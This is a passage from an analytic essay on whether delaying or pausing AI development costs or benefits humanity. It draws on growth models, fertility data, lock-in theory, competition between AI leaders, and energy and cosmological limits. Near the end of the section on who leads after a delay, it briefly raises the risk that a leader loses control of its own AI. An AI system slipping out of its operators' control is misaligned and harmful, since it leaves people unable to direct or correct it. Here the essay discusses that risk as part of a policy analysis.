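Jones also considers a delay to a different policy, birth subsidies. In the fuller version of his model, parents choose how many children to have. They ignore the ideas their children might give to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by subsidising births.

But the subsidy can come too late. As knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, each extra person's ideas add less to what people already know. On Jones's numbers, once productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, those ideas no longer justify raising more children, and even the best policy leads to an empty planet. If he is right, a society that delays past that point would no longer choose lasting growth, though it could have chosen it earlier.

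Jones doesn't say when that point would come, but his equations imply it would take about 260 years if population shrinks by 0.5% a year and productivity growth starts at 2%.

### How a delay could forfeit AI

Jones mentions AI as one way out, because machines could go on finding ideas as the number of people fell. But people have to invent those machines first, which suggests an argument against delay:

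1. AI that can take over research needs knowledge that people don't yet have.
2. Human research may run down before it produces that knowledge.
3. A long enough delay could therefore forfeit the transition to AI altogether.

The loss would then be the much larger one of never having AI at all.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill expects stagnation for similar reasons, since ideas are getting harder to find and the population looking for them may shrink. He also sees AI as a possible escape. His main worry is that humanity could get stuck at a dangerous level of technology, like a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. This is a good reason to avoid centuries without progress, but a much weaker reason to avoid a short pause.

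A delay forfeits AI only if AI still needs more research than people will do with the delay, but no more than they would have done without it. If AI needs only a little more research, people will develop it even after a long delay, and if it needs more than people would ever do, they won't develop it even without a delay. If people would otherwise do another 100 years' worth of research in total, a one-year halt forfeits AI only if AI needs between 99 and 100 years' worth.

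The table shows how long a complete halt to AI research could last before the remaining effort was too small to complete the research. It assumes that AI's share of research stays the same and that no knowledge is lost during the halt. The last column follows a low-fertility scenario from the United Nations (UN), in which the population falls from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The table extends this decline of about 0.5% a year indefinitely.

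| Research AI still needs, in years at today's effort | Longest halt if effort shrinks by 1% a year from now | Longest halt in the UN's low-fertility scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 years | about 780 years |
| 20 | 160 years | about 500 years |
| 50 | 69 years | about 320 years |
| 90 | 11 years | about 200 years |

A halt of a few years matters only in the bottom row of the table, and only if the decline is already under way. Most of the evidence about how much research AI needs suggests that the answer is near the top of the table. Without that evidence, someone might treat every amount up to 100 years' worth as equally likely. A one-year halt would then have a 1% chance of forfeiting AI, which would be a serious risk given the stakes.

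### How much research AI still needs

AI already does part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues loosely estimate that its feedback into AI research is more than half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration would require. Taking over all research is much harder than speeding up some of it, but it would be surprising if closing the remaining gap took anything like a century of research at today's level of effort.

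AI can also prevent stagnation without replacing researchers completely. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, AI that raises each one's productivity by 1% a year offsets the decline. A ban on better models would remove most of this protection, because existing models would raise productivity only once.

The fields that AI depends on have advanced much faster than the economy as a whole. For computer chips, the earlier estimates were a φ of about 0.8 and growth of 35% a year. If the number of chip researchers fell by 1% a year from now on, chip density would still rise about 33,000-fold under the formula before levelling off. Physical limits would surely stop the rise sooner, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows why the economy-wide figure of 1.6 is a poor guide to whether people would run out of ideas for better computers.

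None of this proves that AI able to do all research is close. Some essential insight might be missing, and nobody can say how long it would take to find. But the argument about delay holds only if building such AI is so hard that generations of researchers could barely manage it.

### Whether research effort will shrink

The United Nations (2024) projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. On these figures, the world would have more potential researchers in 2100 than it has today.

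The UN's projection is probably too high. Wood Mackenzie notes that China's birth rate in 2025 was 5.6 per thousand people, against the 6.2 the UN had expected, and that its population was already 9.6 million below the projection. The UN also assumes that fertility will recover somewhat in countries where it is very low. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks this assumption "does not make a lot of sense", according to AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*.

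Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026. They fitted a model to 236 countries and found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 and levelling off in none, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They expect population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056, as the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reports in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

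Even in these lower projections, world population peaks about three decades from now, so a delay of one year, or of ten, would end while the population was still growing. In the UN's low scenario, world population in 2100 is about the same as it was in 2011, when research was not in decline.

The number of researchers may start to fall before world population does. Much of the world's research takes place in East Asia, Europe and Russia. These regions face significant population declines over the next 25 years, according to *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2025). Most of the children who keep world population growing will live in poorer countries, where few people now get the chance to do research.

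Drawing more researchers from a given population could offset some of the effect of population decline. In his earlier paper on past and future growth, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. If better opportunities tripled the number of researchers that a given population supplies, the remaining research would rise from 100 years' worth to 300. With *g* at 1% and φ at −2, the final level of knowledge would be 2.2 times today's instead of 1.6. If the tripling happened gradually, it could offset a 1% annual fall in population for 110 years.

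Untapped talent could be drawn into research only once, however, and better education can't make up for falling numbers indefinitely either. Jones points out that 20 years of schooling makes a researcher more productive, but giving every generation the same 20 years doesn't make each one more productive than the last. Untapped talent therefore postpones stagnation, probably by generations, but doesn't rule it out.

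### Whether fertility could recover

Jones's result requires fertility to stay low indefinitely. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) also considers futures in which fertility recovers. If fertility returned to replacement, the population would stabilize, and the total amount of future research would no longer have a limit. For example, if the number of researchers halved and then held steady, research that would take 50 years at today's effort would take at most a century, so AI would still arrive, but later.

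Geruso and Spears distinguish between the births in a given year and the number of children that women born in a given period eventually have, because only the second determines the size of the next generation. Where that number has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. Policies meant to raise birth rates can change annual births a lot, but mostly by changing when people have children rather than how many they have. Geruso and Spears conclude that persistently low fertility is likely.

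This evidence covers decades, though, and the Empty Planet takes centuries. Over that time, groups that have many children could become a much larger share of the population. Jones gives the example of Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have had more than seven children each in recent decades. If 1% of people belonged to groups that doubled every generation, while everyone else's numbers shrank by a quarter, world population would fall to a little under half its starting level after four generations and then grow again. The high-fertility groups would become the majority in the fifth generation.

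The example assumes that children keep their parents' habits, and many don't. Recent declines in fertility have been concentrated in poorer countries and among less educated women, which counts against the idea that any large group is immune. But stagnation would be permanent only if every group in the world kept having too few children indefinitely. That seems a much stronger claim than the prediction that birth rates will stay low for the next fifty years.

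Jones mentions one more possibility. If medicine reduced mortality to zero, the population could grow even with very few births.

### Rising incomes with fewer people

Other economists have built models in which income per person keeps rising as the population falls. The simplest reason is that fewer people share the same machines and buildings. *Mankiw–Romer–Weil Model with Declining Population* (Sasaki, Hori and colleagues, 2023) adds education to the Solow model and finds that income per person grows in every case examined.

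Their model doesn't refute Jones's argument, because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate whatever happens to the population. When the population falls slowly, income grows at that assumed rate. Sharing the machines among fewer people raises income further only if the population shrinks faster than the rate of wear and tear plus the rate of technical progress. With wear and tear of 3% a year and technical progress of 1%, the population would have to fall by more than 4% a year. Japan's population fell by 0.19% a year between 2010 and 2020.

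Jones makes the same criticism of earlier models of this kind. He also doubts that more capital per person could sustain growth by itself, and asks whether Robinson Crusoe, alone on an earth full of land and resources, would have an enormous income. In a related model, Sasaki lets robots replace workers and finds that growth can continue if people save enough. But this result depends on the automation already existing, which a delay might prevent.

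Historical evidence poses a more serious challenge. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth from 1970 to 2020. A birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 27% higher output per working-age adult by 2020, and total output was no lower. The 27% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 5% to 49%, but the paper also finds a weaker version of the same pattern among regions of the United States.

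A shortage of young workers may push companies to develop and adopt labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates produced more labour-saving patents and had faster productivity growth. Military deaths in the Second World War, which mostly removed young adults, predicted higher output per worker later on, while total war deaths predicted lower output. This suggests that the shortage of young workers, rather than the smaller population, raised productivity.

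These comparisons have the same weakness as the evidence from past interruptions. A country with few births could copy ideas from other countries, but the world as a whole would have no one to copy from if its population shrank.

But the finding weakens the argument about AI in another way. If scarce workers make automation more profitable, a shrinking population would devote a larger share of its research to AI and other machines that replace people, even as total research fell. People might then build AI sooner than the table implies.

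### What a delay of generations would risk

A delay long enough for the argument to matter would probably require a ban that governments kept renewing or a disaster that set back the whole economy. The table assumes that researchers could resume the work where it stopped, even generations later. But the American nuclear industry struggled after a gap of only thirty years, and people might forget far more over a century or two.

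Jones shows that if knowledge decays at a steady rate, living standards in a shrinking population eventually fall instead of levelling off. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, whose people lost technology over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, and written records make them less likely now. But making advanced chips also takes specialised factories, experienced staff and enough customers to pay for them, and a much smaller population might not be able to sustain them all.

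The case against a delay of several generations is reasonable, though it depends on low fertility lasting for centuries and on AI being much harder to build than it now appears. A delay of a few years adds almost nothing to the risk of stagnation unless it turns into a much longer delay.

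## Whether a delayed transition reaches the same destination

Even if a short delay doesn't stop people from building advanced AI, it could change which kind of AI they build, who controls it and which laws govern it. Treating the delay as a pure time shift rules this out, because it assumes the world ends up the same with or without the delay. *The right way to regulate AI*, in the Oman Observer, makes this assumption about AI's benefits, arguing that a pause "would only delay" them.

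A process is *path dependent* if early events permanently affect the odds of its possible long-run outcomes. If history ran twice under the same rules but with different luck in the first few years, that early luck could leave a path-dependent process in different states for good, while other processes would eventually settle into the same state. A delay might therefore change the long-run outcome of a path-dependent process.

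### How early luck picks a winner

The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for users, and each improves as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and keep whatever they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

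Someone who prefers A gets a payoff of $a + r\,n_A$ from choosing it and $b + r\,n_B$ from choosing B. Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already adopted each technology, *r* is the gain from each extra user, and *a* is larger than *b*. This person switches to B when B's lead is large enough:

$$n_B-n_A>\frac{a-b}{r}.$$

Suppose everyone abandons their natural preference once the other technology is ten adopters ahead. Until then, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adopter. From an even start, it takes 100 adopters, on average, for either technology to get ten ahead. Everyone then chooses the leader, which improves it further. If A starts *x* adopters ahead, its chance of winning is (*x* + 10)/20, so a head start of three raises its chance from 50% to 65%.

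A small subsidy for B could tip the balance early on, but it does nothing once A is far enough ahead.

The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose all adopters are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 8 but gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more valuable to the next person, so everyone else chooses it too. The 21st adopter gets 30 from A, but would have got 68 from B if the first twenty had chosen B.

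The effects of early luck fade when technologies get worse or more expensive with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In Arthur's model, two technologies of this kind end up with equal shares whatever happens at the start.

An earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars this way. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Arthur cites later engineering work suggesting that steam might have been the better choice with equal development, though he warns against taking such claims at face value.

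If everyone in the model waited a year and then arrived in the same order, the same technology would win a year late. A delay changes the odds only if something else changes during the wait. For example, if the share of people who naturally prefer A rose from 50% to 55%, A's chance of winning from a level start would rise to 88%.

The effect of a pause therefore depends on which activities it stops. If companies stopped developing new AI designs while customers kept adopting existing ones, the leading design would move closer to lock-in. If adoption slowed while research continued, rival designs would have more time to catch up.

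### How often lock-in does avoidable harm

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects but doubt that many of these choices were avoidable mistakes. Sometimes the choice was as good as any other, and sometimes it turned out badly in a way nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count the result as inefficient only when people could have recognised and achieved a better option.

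They think such cases are hard to find because a costly mistake gives people a reason to fix it. If switching to a better technology would cost more than it gained, staying with the old one is not a mistake. They also dispute the standard examples, including the claims that the VHS video format beat a superior rival, Beta, and that the QWERTY keyboard is much worse than the Dvorak keyboard.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI companies will get stuck with a slightly worse product. It is weaker for laws, military power or control over advanced AI, where a better arrangement can't simply win customers from a worse one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) apply their claim that the evidence is missing only to private markets, and say that less is known elsewhere.

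Their definition also excludes mistakes nobody could have foreseen. Such mistakes can still do lasting damage, and a delay could help if it let people discover them before committing themselves.

### Research that follows the leader

Researchers, like users, can lock in a technology. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012) modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty technology. When the two are close substitutes, scientists earn more by improving whichever is already ahead, so if dirty technology leads, research widens its lead. Taxes and research subsidies can move scientists to clean technology. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, the subsidies can stop because profit will keep scientists working on it.

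Waiting to redirect research from dirty to clean technology makes the transition longer. Suppose the technology scientists work on improves by 2% a year while the other stands still. Each year of waiting then adds 2% to dirty technology's lead and another year to the time clean technology needs to catch up.

Freezing all AI research for a year would leave every approach in the same relative position, so researchers would probably return to whichever was ahead before. Slowing only the riskiest work would narrow its lead. This is the aim of *differential progress*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to advance protective technologies before dangerous ones instead of changing the speed of everything together.

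Suppose dangerous AI is three years away but the methods for controlling it need four more years of work. A one-year pause in building more capable AI closes the gap if safety research continues at full speed. If safety research runs at half speed because there are no new models to study, a gap of six months remains. If safety research stops too, the gap stays at one year, though legislatures and regulators still gain a year.

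### Waiting for evidence of harm

A delay can also improve the outcome by giving people time to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each sector decides when to replace an old technology with a faster-improving new one. Nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

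The rule in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* amounts to adopting the new technology once

$$\text{yearly gain}>p\times h\times s\times\text{cost of being stuck},$$

where *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, *h* is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, and *s* is the chance that a sector then can't switch back.

Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and improves by 2% a year, while the new one produces 125 and improves by 3%. The discount rate is 5%. If disaster strikes, the new technology does damage worth one and a half times its output, so a sector that is stuck with it does more harm than good. Over all future years, a stuck sector loses about 6,460 in present value, including the output the old technology would have produced. If *p* is 20%, *h* is 5% and *s* is 50%, the expected loss is about 32 a year. This exceeds the gain of 25 from switching,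 so the sector should wait.

After about three years without a disaster, *p* falls to 18% and the yearly gain grows to about 31, which is enough to justify adoption. A sector where the damage would only cancel out the new technology's output faces an expected loss of about 17 and should adopt immediately. The economy therefore adopts the technology gradually, starting where mistakes would do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

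They also find that faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the new technology in the example improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the best wait would be about six years instead of three. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, so being stuck with a faster-improving one causes more harm.

Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will adopt AI too early. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

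This argument favors gradual use of AI more than a halt to its development. Under the adoption rule, evidence arrives over time even if nobody uses the technology. But many harms, such as any that AI tutors do to children, will appear only when people use AI. A pause on all use would reveal little about these harms and would also block low-risk uses that the model would allow immediately.

### Who leads after a delay

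A country or company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. If it is six months ahead and stops for a year, it resumes six months behind. How much this matters depends on whether leads in AI shrink or grow by themselves.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing groups of countries. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in AI quality and *z* its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. In the simplest case, where chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the advantages change at yearly rates of

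$$\dot x = ax+bz,\qquad \dot z=cx+dz.$$

The coefficient *a* is negative if rivals catch up by copying the leader's technology, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. The coefficient *b* measures how much the leader learns from wider use, *c* measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *d* measures how fast a lead in use fades.

The lead grows if *a* + *d* is above zero or if *bc* is greater than *ad*. The second condition can hold even if each lead would fade on its own. For example, if *a* and *d* are both −0.2 and *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the lead still grows because *bc* is 0.09 and *ad* is only 0.04.

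If wider use had no effect, a 22% lead in AI quality would shrink to about 5% after ten years with *a* = −0.14. With *a* = +0.14, the leader's AI would be more than twice as good as its rival's by then.

Sytsma's full model adds limits on chips and data centres. The leader can lose its advantage when it runs short of hardware, or strengthen it by spending its extra income on more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, with head starts of three months to two years and a wide range of values for the feedbacks. The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of them. After twenty years, the leader was at least 100 times richer than its rival in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the remaining runs, it was only about 30% richer on average.

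These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they aren't probabilities. He draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and that range alone makes AI quality reinforce itself in 62.5% of the draws. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation that relies on guesses about how much of a software lead rivals would fail to copy. If the upper limit were lower, many more leads would fade.

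Other assumptions make lasting dominance easier. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and that the strength of each feedback stays constant, so rivals don't try harder to copy the leader as they fall further behind. The model also leaves out alliances and other political responses.

The comparison between head starts is more useful than the overall shares. Extending the head start from three months to two years barely changed how many leads faded, but it made the leads that lasted larger. So if leads reinforce themselves, losing first place could matter much more than losing a few months of progress. A pause that both sides observed would avoid this problem because it would leave their order unchanged.

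Falling behind may also be hard to reverse. Sytsma tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times richer. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware kept the gap below a hundredfold in 93% of the runs where AI quality did not reinforce itself, but in only 12% of the runs where it did.

This doesn't show that a careful leader should race ahead. Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators intend, which leaves out the danger that a slowdown is supposed to reduce. He also doesn't judge whether dominance would be good or bad. Being first does not make the outcome safe if the leader is likely to lose control of its own AI.

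### Temporary rules that stay

A pause could also make the outcome worse by becoming permanent. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that institutions are path dependent partly because people coordinate by expecting one another to follow the existing rules. An organisation's shared codes and channels of communication are also expensive to replace, like long-lasting equipment. If governments created an agency to enforce an AI pause, staff would build careers around the agency and companies would plan on the pause continuing.

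Even a modest chance that a short pause becomes a long one can greatly increase the expected loss of output. In the earlier example of growth rising from 2% to 10%, an 8% chance that a one-year pause lasted fifty years would roughly double the expected loss at the end of those fifty years, because a fifty-year pause loses so much more output than a one-year pause.

Some past restrictions on technology were brief, while others lasted for decades. In 1974, American biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year, and most of the work resumed. By contrast, the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban lasted more than fifty years.

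The biologists wanted to resume their work and helped write the conditions for doing so, while few companies had a supersonic business to defend. AI companies have large businesses to defend, so they would probably push hard to end a pause. But established companies might be happy to keep licensing rules that made it harder for newcomers to compete. An automatic expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win a new vote to keep the rules.

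Restrictions can also hold back safer designs. A limit on computing power for new training runs could favour companies that keep modifying existing models over a newcomer that wants to train a more transparent one from scratch. In Arthur's model, the existing design would gain more adopters while the new one was delayed.

### A better destination or an earlier arrival

If output eventually levels off at a high ceiling, delaying the transition by a year loses about one year of output at that ceiling. An improvement in where the economy ends up can make up for that loss, and the longer the improvement lasts, the smaller it needs to be.

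| How long the improvement lasts | Improvement that offsets a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 2% |
| 100 years | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | 0.0001% |

A 1% improvement that lasts 1,000 years adds as much output as ten years at the ceiling, so a one-year delay that caused it would gain nine years of output overall. If the delay instead made each of those years 1% worse, it would lose eleven. Extending the delay from one year to two would lose only one more year if it didn't change the destination further. Whether the delay makes the destination better or worse therefore matters much more than its exact length.

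Uncertainty about whether a delay will make later years better or worse reduces the expected gain. If there is a 55% chance that the delay makes every year 1% better and a 45% chance that it makes every year 1% worse, the expected improvement is only 0.1%. Over 1,000 years, that would be just enough to offset the loss from the delay.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies here too. If people would have corrected the problem after fifty years anyway, avoiding a 1% loss saves only half a year of output, less than the delay loses. Discounting the future also increases the improvement needed to justify the delay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the improvement must be about 3% even if it lasts forever.

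A short, coordinated slowdown during which safety research continues seems more likely to improve the long-run outcome than to worsen it. A long pause by one careful developer seems more likely to worsen it, especially if rivals are close behind.

### What would reveal the direction

Researchers can measure some of the steps leading to the distant outcome, even though nobody can observe the outcome itself in advance. During a slowdown, they could track whether developers were fixing serious safety failures faster than they were finding new ones. If the backlog of unfixed failures stayed the same, the extra time would not be improving safety much.

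Staggered adoption could show whether late adopters learn from early ones. A gradual rollout is useful if hospitals that adopt an AI system two years late avoid the mistakes of those that went first, but it achieves little if they repeat them. Organisations could also try working without AI for a week to find out whether they could still give it up.

Governments could judge the danger of losing a lead by measuring how many months separate the leading developers and whether that gap closes when one of them slows down. They would also need to compare the developers' safety practices, since a change of leader matters much less if the new leader is equally careful. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use spreads, how much of the income from it pays for new hardware, and how much wider use improves the technology. If all three were high, the loss of a lead would be more likely to last.

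The risk that a pause becomes permanent should be visible when a government first renews it. A pause extended to finish a particular safety test still has a foreseeable end, but if the government doesn't say what would allow work to resume, a permanent stop has become more likely.

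## Physical limits and the resources lost while waiting

If AI is delayed by a year, people cannot later recover the sunlight that goes unused during that year. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year carries more than 8,000 times as much energy as people use.

Physical limits therefore both reduce and add to the losses from a delay. They cap output, so the gap between the delayed and undelayed worlds nearly closes once both reach the cap. But some resources run down or move out of reach during the wait, which leaves a small permanent gap.

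### How long energy use could keep growing

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, and nearly all of it ended up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that this heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre from the Sun, so today's waste heat adds very little.

In their model, the Earth warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so waste heat of *Q* watts per square metre raises the average temperature by

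$$\Delta T = 288\left[\left(1+\frac{Q}{238}\right)^{1/4}-1\right]\ \text{degrees},$$

where 288 is the present average in kelvin. Six degrees of warming, which may be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity, would take about 510 times today's energy use. At 42 degrees, the Earth could lose much of its water.

Balbi and Lingam mostly consider growth of 1–3% a year. The table also applies their formula to faster growth, counting from 2022. The energy outputs of the Sun and the Milky Way in its last two rows come from Ord (2021), *The Edges of Our Universe*.

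| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 degrees | 510 | 315 | 65 | 24 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42 degrees | 4,300 | 422 | 88 | 32 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,400 | 457 | 95 | 34 |
| All the light of the Sun | 2 × 10^13 | 1,545 | 321 | 117 |
| All the light of the Milky Way | 2 × 10^24 | 2,824 | 587 | 213 |

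If better engineering cut waste heat by 90%, these dates would come only 24 years later at 10% growth and nine years later at 30%.

Solar power produces less extra heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. In the model, perfect solar panels add 30% as much heat as a power station that supplies the same energy. But solar panels take up land, and real ones turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity. Covering all dry land with them would supply roughly 490 times the energy used today. If energy use grew 10% a year, it would reach that level after 65 years.

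Materials would probably last longer. Steelmakers produce about 1.9 billion tonnes a year, and iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust. If steel production grew by 10% a year, it would take about 190 years to use all the iron in the crust, or 73 years at 30%. People can also recycle iron, which they can't do with waste heat.

A limit on energy isn't quite a limit on output, since people may learn to produce more with each unit of energy. If the energy needed per unit of output fell by 2% a year, output could grow at 10% a year for 83 years instead of 65 before reaching the six-degree limit.

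If energy use grows 10% a year until it hits that limit, a world that freezes growth for the first year reaches the limit in year 66 instead of year 65. The gap in energy use between the delayed and undelayed worlds then closes, as it would under any ceiling.

Moving industry into space would avoid heating the Earth and make far more sunlight available, but the speed of travel eventually limits growth. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach all of it in 3,000 years, let alone 213. The last row of the table therefore can't happen on schedule at any of these growth rates.

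### Settling outwards from the Sun

Suppose settlers spread out from the Sun in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. After *t* years they have reached everything within 0.1*t* light years, a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. If they leave a year late, the share they are missing is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)^3\approx\frac{3}{t}.$$

Space near the Sun contains about four stars per 1,000 cubic light years. After a century, the settlers have reached about 17 stars, and a one-year delay leaves them half a star behind on average, or 3%. After a thousand years, they have reached about 17,000 stars, and the same delay leaves them 50 behind, or 0.3%.

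If settlers travel at a constant speed, the number of stars they reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so within about ten thousand years they would reach its upper and lower edges, and the number would then grow more like the square of time. Beyond the Milky Way, galaxies come in clumps with large gaps between them. According to Ord, cosmologists usually treat matter as evenly spread only on scales above about 300 million light years.

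Even growth with the cube of time eventually becomes slower than ordinary economic growth. Its yearly rate after *t* years is 3/*t*, which falls below 2% after 150 years. An economy that kept growing at 2% from then on would have to get more and more out of each star.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

The expansion of the universe probably limits how far settlers can travel. Without that limit, the number of missing stars would grow indefinitely. In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), a constant *dark energy* makes the space between groups of galaxies expand faster and faster. Light that leaves the Earth now will never reach a galaxy that is more than 16.5 billion light years away today. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and Ord calls them the *affectable universe*.

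To find how fast this region shrinks, he measures every distance as it is today, which removes the effect of expansion. On that scale, light that set out at the Big Bang could travel at most 62.9 billion light years, even with unlimited time. It has already covered 46.4 billion of them, so light leaving now can cover only the remaining 16.5 billion. Light that leaves next year has missed a year of travel and will get about one light year less far. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost in a year is

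$$1-\left(\frac{16.5\times10^9-1}{16.5\times10^9}\right)^3\approx\frac{3}{16.5\times10^9}=\frac{1}{5.5\times10^9}.$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay would lose the same share of them. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could reach a thousandth as many galaxies, and a year's delay would lose 0.003 galaxies on average.

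Two other calculations put the limit at nearly the same distance. Astronomers often describe a galaxy's distance by its *redshift*, the amount by which the universe's expansion has stretched its light. Ord and *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put the limit at a redshift of 1.8, while *A Map of the Universe* puts it at 1.69.

At a loss of three galaxies a year, waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". In the later paper, he suggests that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. A third of that increase would be enough, because the volume spacecraft can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

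This assumes that the settlers leave a year later. If delaying AI set back work on spacecraft by only a month, the loss would be a twelfth as large.

### If dark energy is fading

The yearly loss also depends on whether dark energy stays constant, which cosmologists now dispute. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve* (March 2025) reported that DESI's data, combined with data from other experiments, showed signs that dark energy is weakening.

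*ΛCDM* (2025) puts the evidence at three to four standard deviations, short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced", while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large survey don't quite fit the standard model either. DESI's full five-year analysis should come in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

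Ord expects roughly the same limits if dark energy weakens but expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, settlers could in principle reach any galaxy eventually, and a year's delay would put no galaxy permanently out of range.

The universe might even collapse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, tested one model of weakening dark energy and found a 93.8% preference for a future change that could lead to collapse. If the collapse were 20 billion years away, for example, a one-year delay would use up one part in 20 billion of the remaining time. The figure of one part in 5 billion is therefore uncertain, but the alternatives don't obviously increase the loss from a short delay.

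### Bostrom's lost lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) measures the loss by the number of people who could have lived. He estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, if an advanced civilisation settled it. He assumes that it contains 10^13 stars and that an average star could support 10^10 biological people, so 10^23 people could be alive at any one time.

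His larger estimate is for simulated minds instead of biological people. Computers built around a star might carry out 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10^17, so the computers around each star could run 10^25 minds.

| | Biological people | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at once around each star | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| Alive at once in the supercluster | 10^23 | 10^38 |
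| Lives lost through a year's delay | 10^21 | 10^36 |
| Total lives if settlement lasts 10 billion years | 10^31 | 10^46 |
| Share lost through a year's delay | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

The yearly losses assume that each life lasts a century, as Bostrom's figures imply. He estimates that each second of delay loses more than 10^13 biological lives, or about 10^29 simulated ones. The 10 billion years in the table is an illustration, and a longer settlement would make the share smaller.

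Unlike Ord, Bostrom counts the people who could have lived around the supercluster's stars during the year of delay. Hardly any of the supercluster moves out of reach in that time. Its centre is about 50 million light years away, and light leaving the Earth tens of billions of years from now could still get there. Bostrom's estimate is the length of the delay multiplied by the ceiling on population, rather than the ceiling on output.

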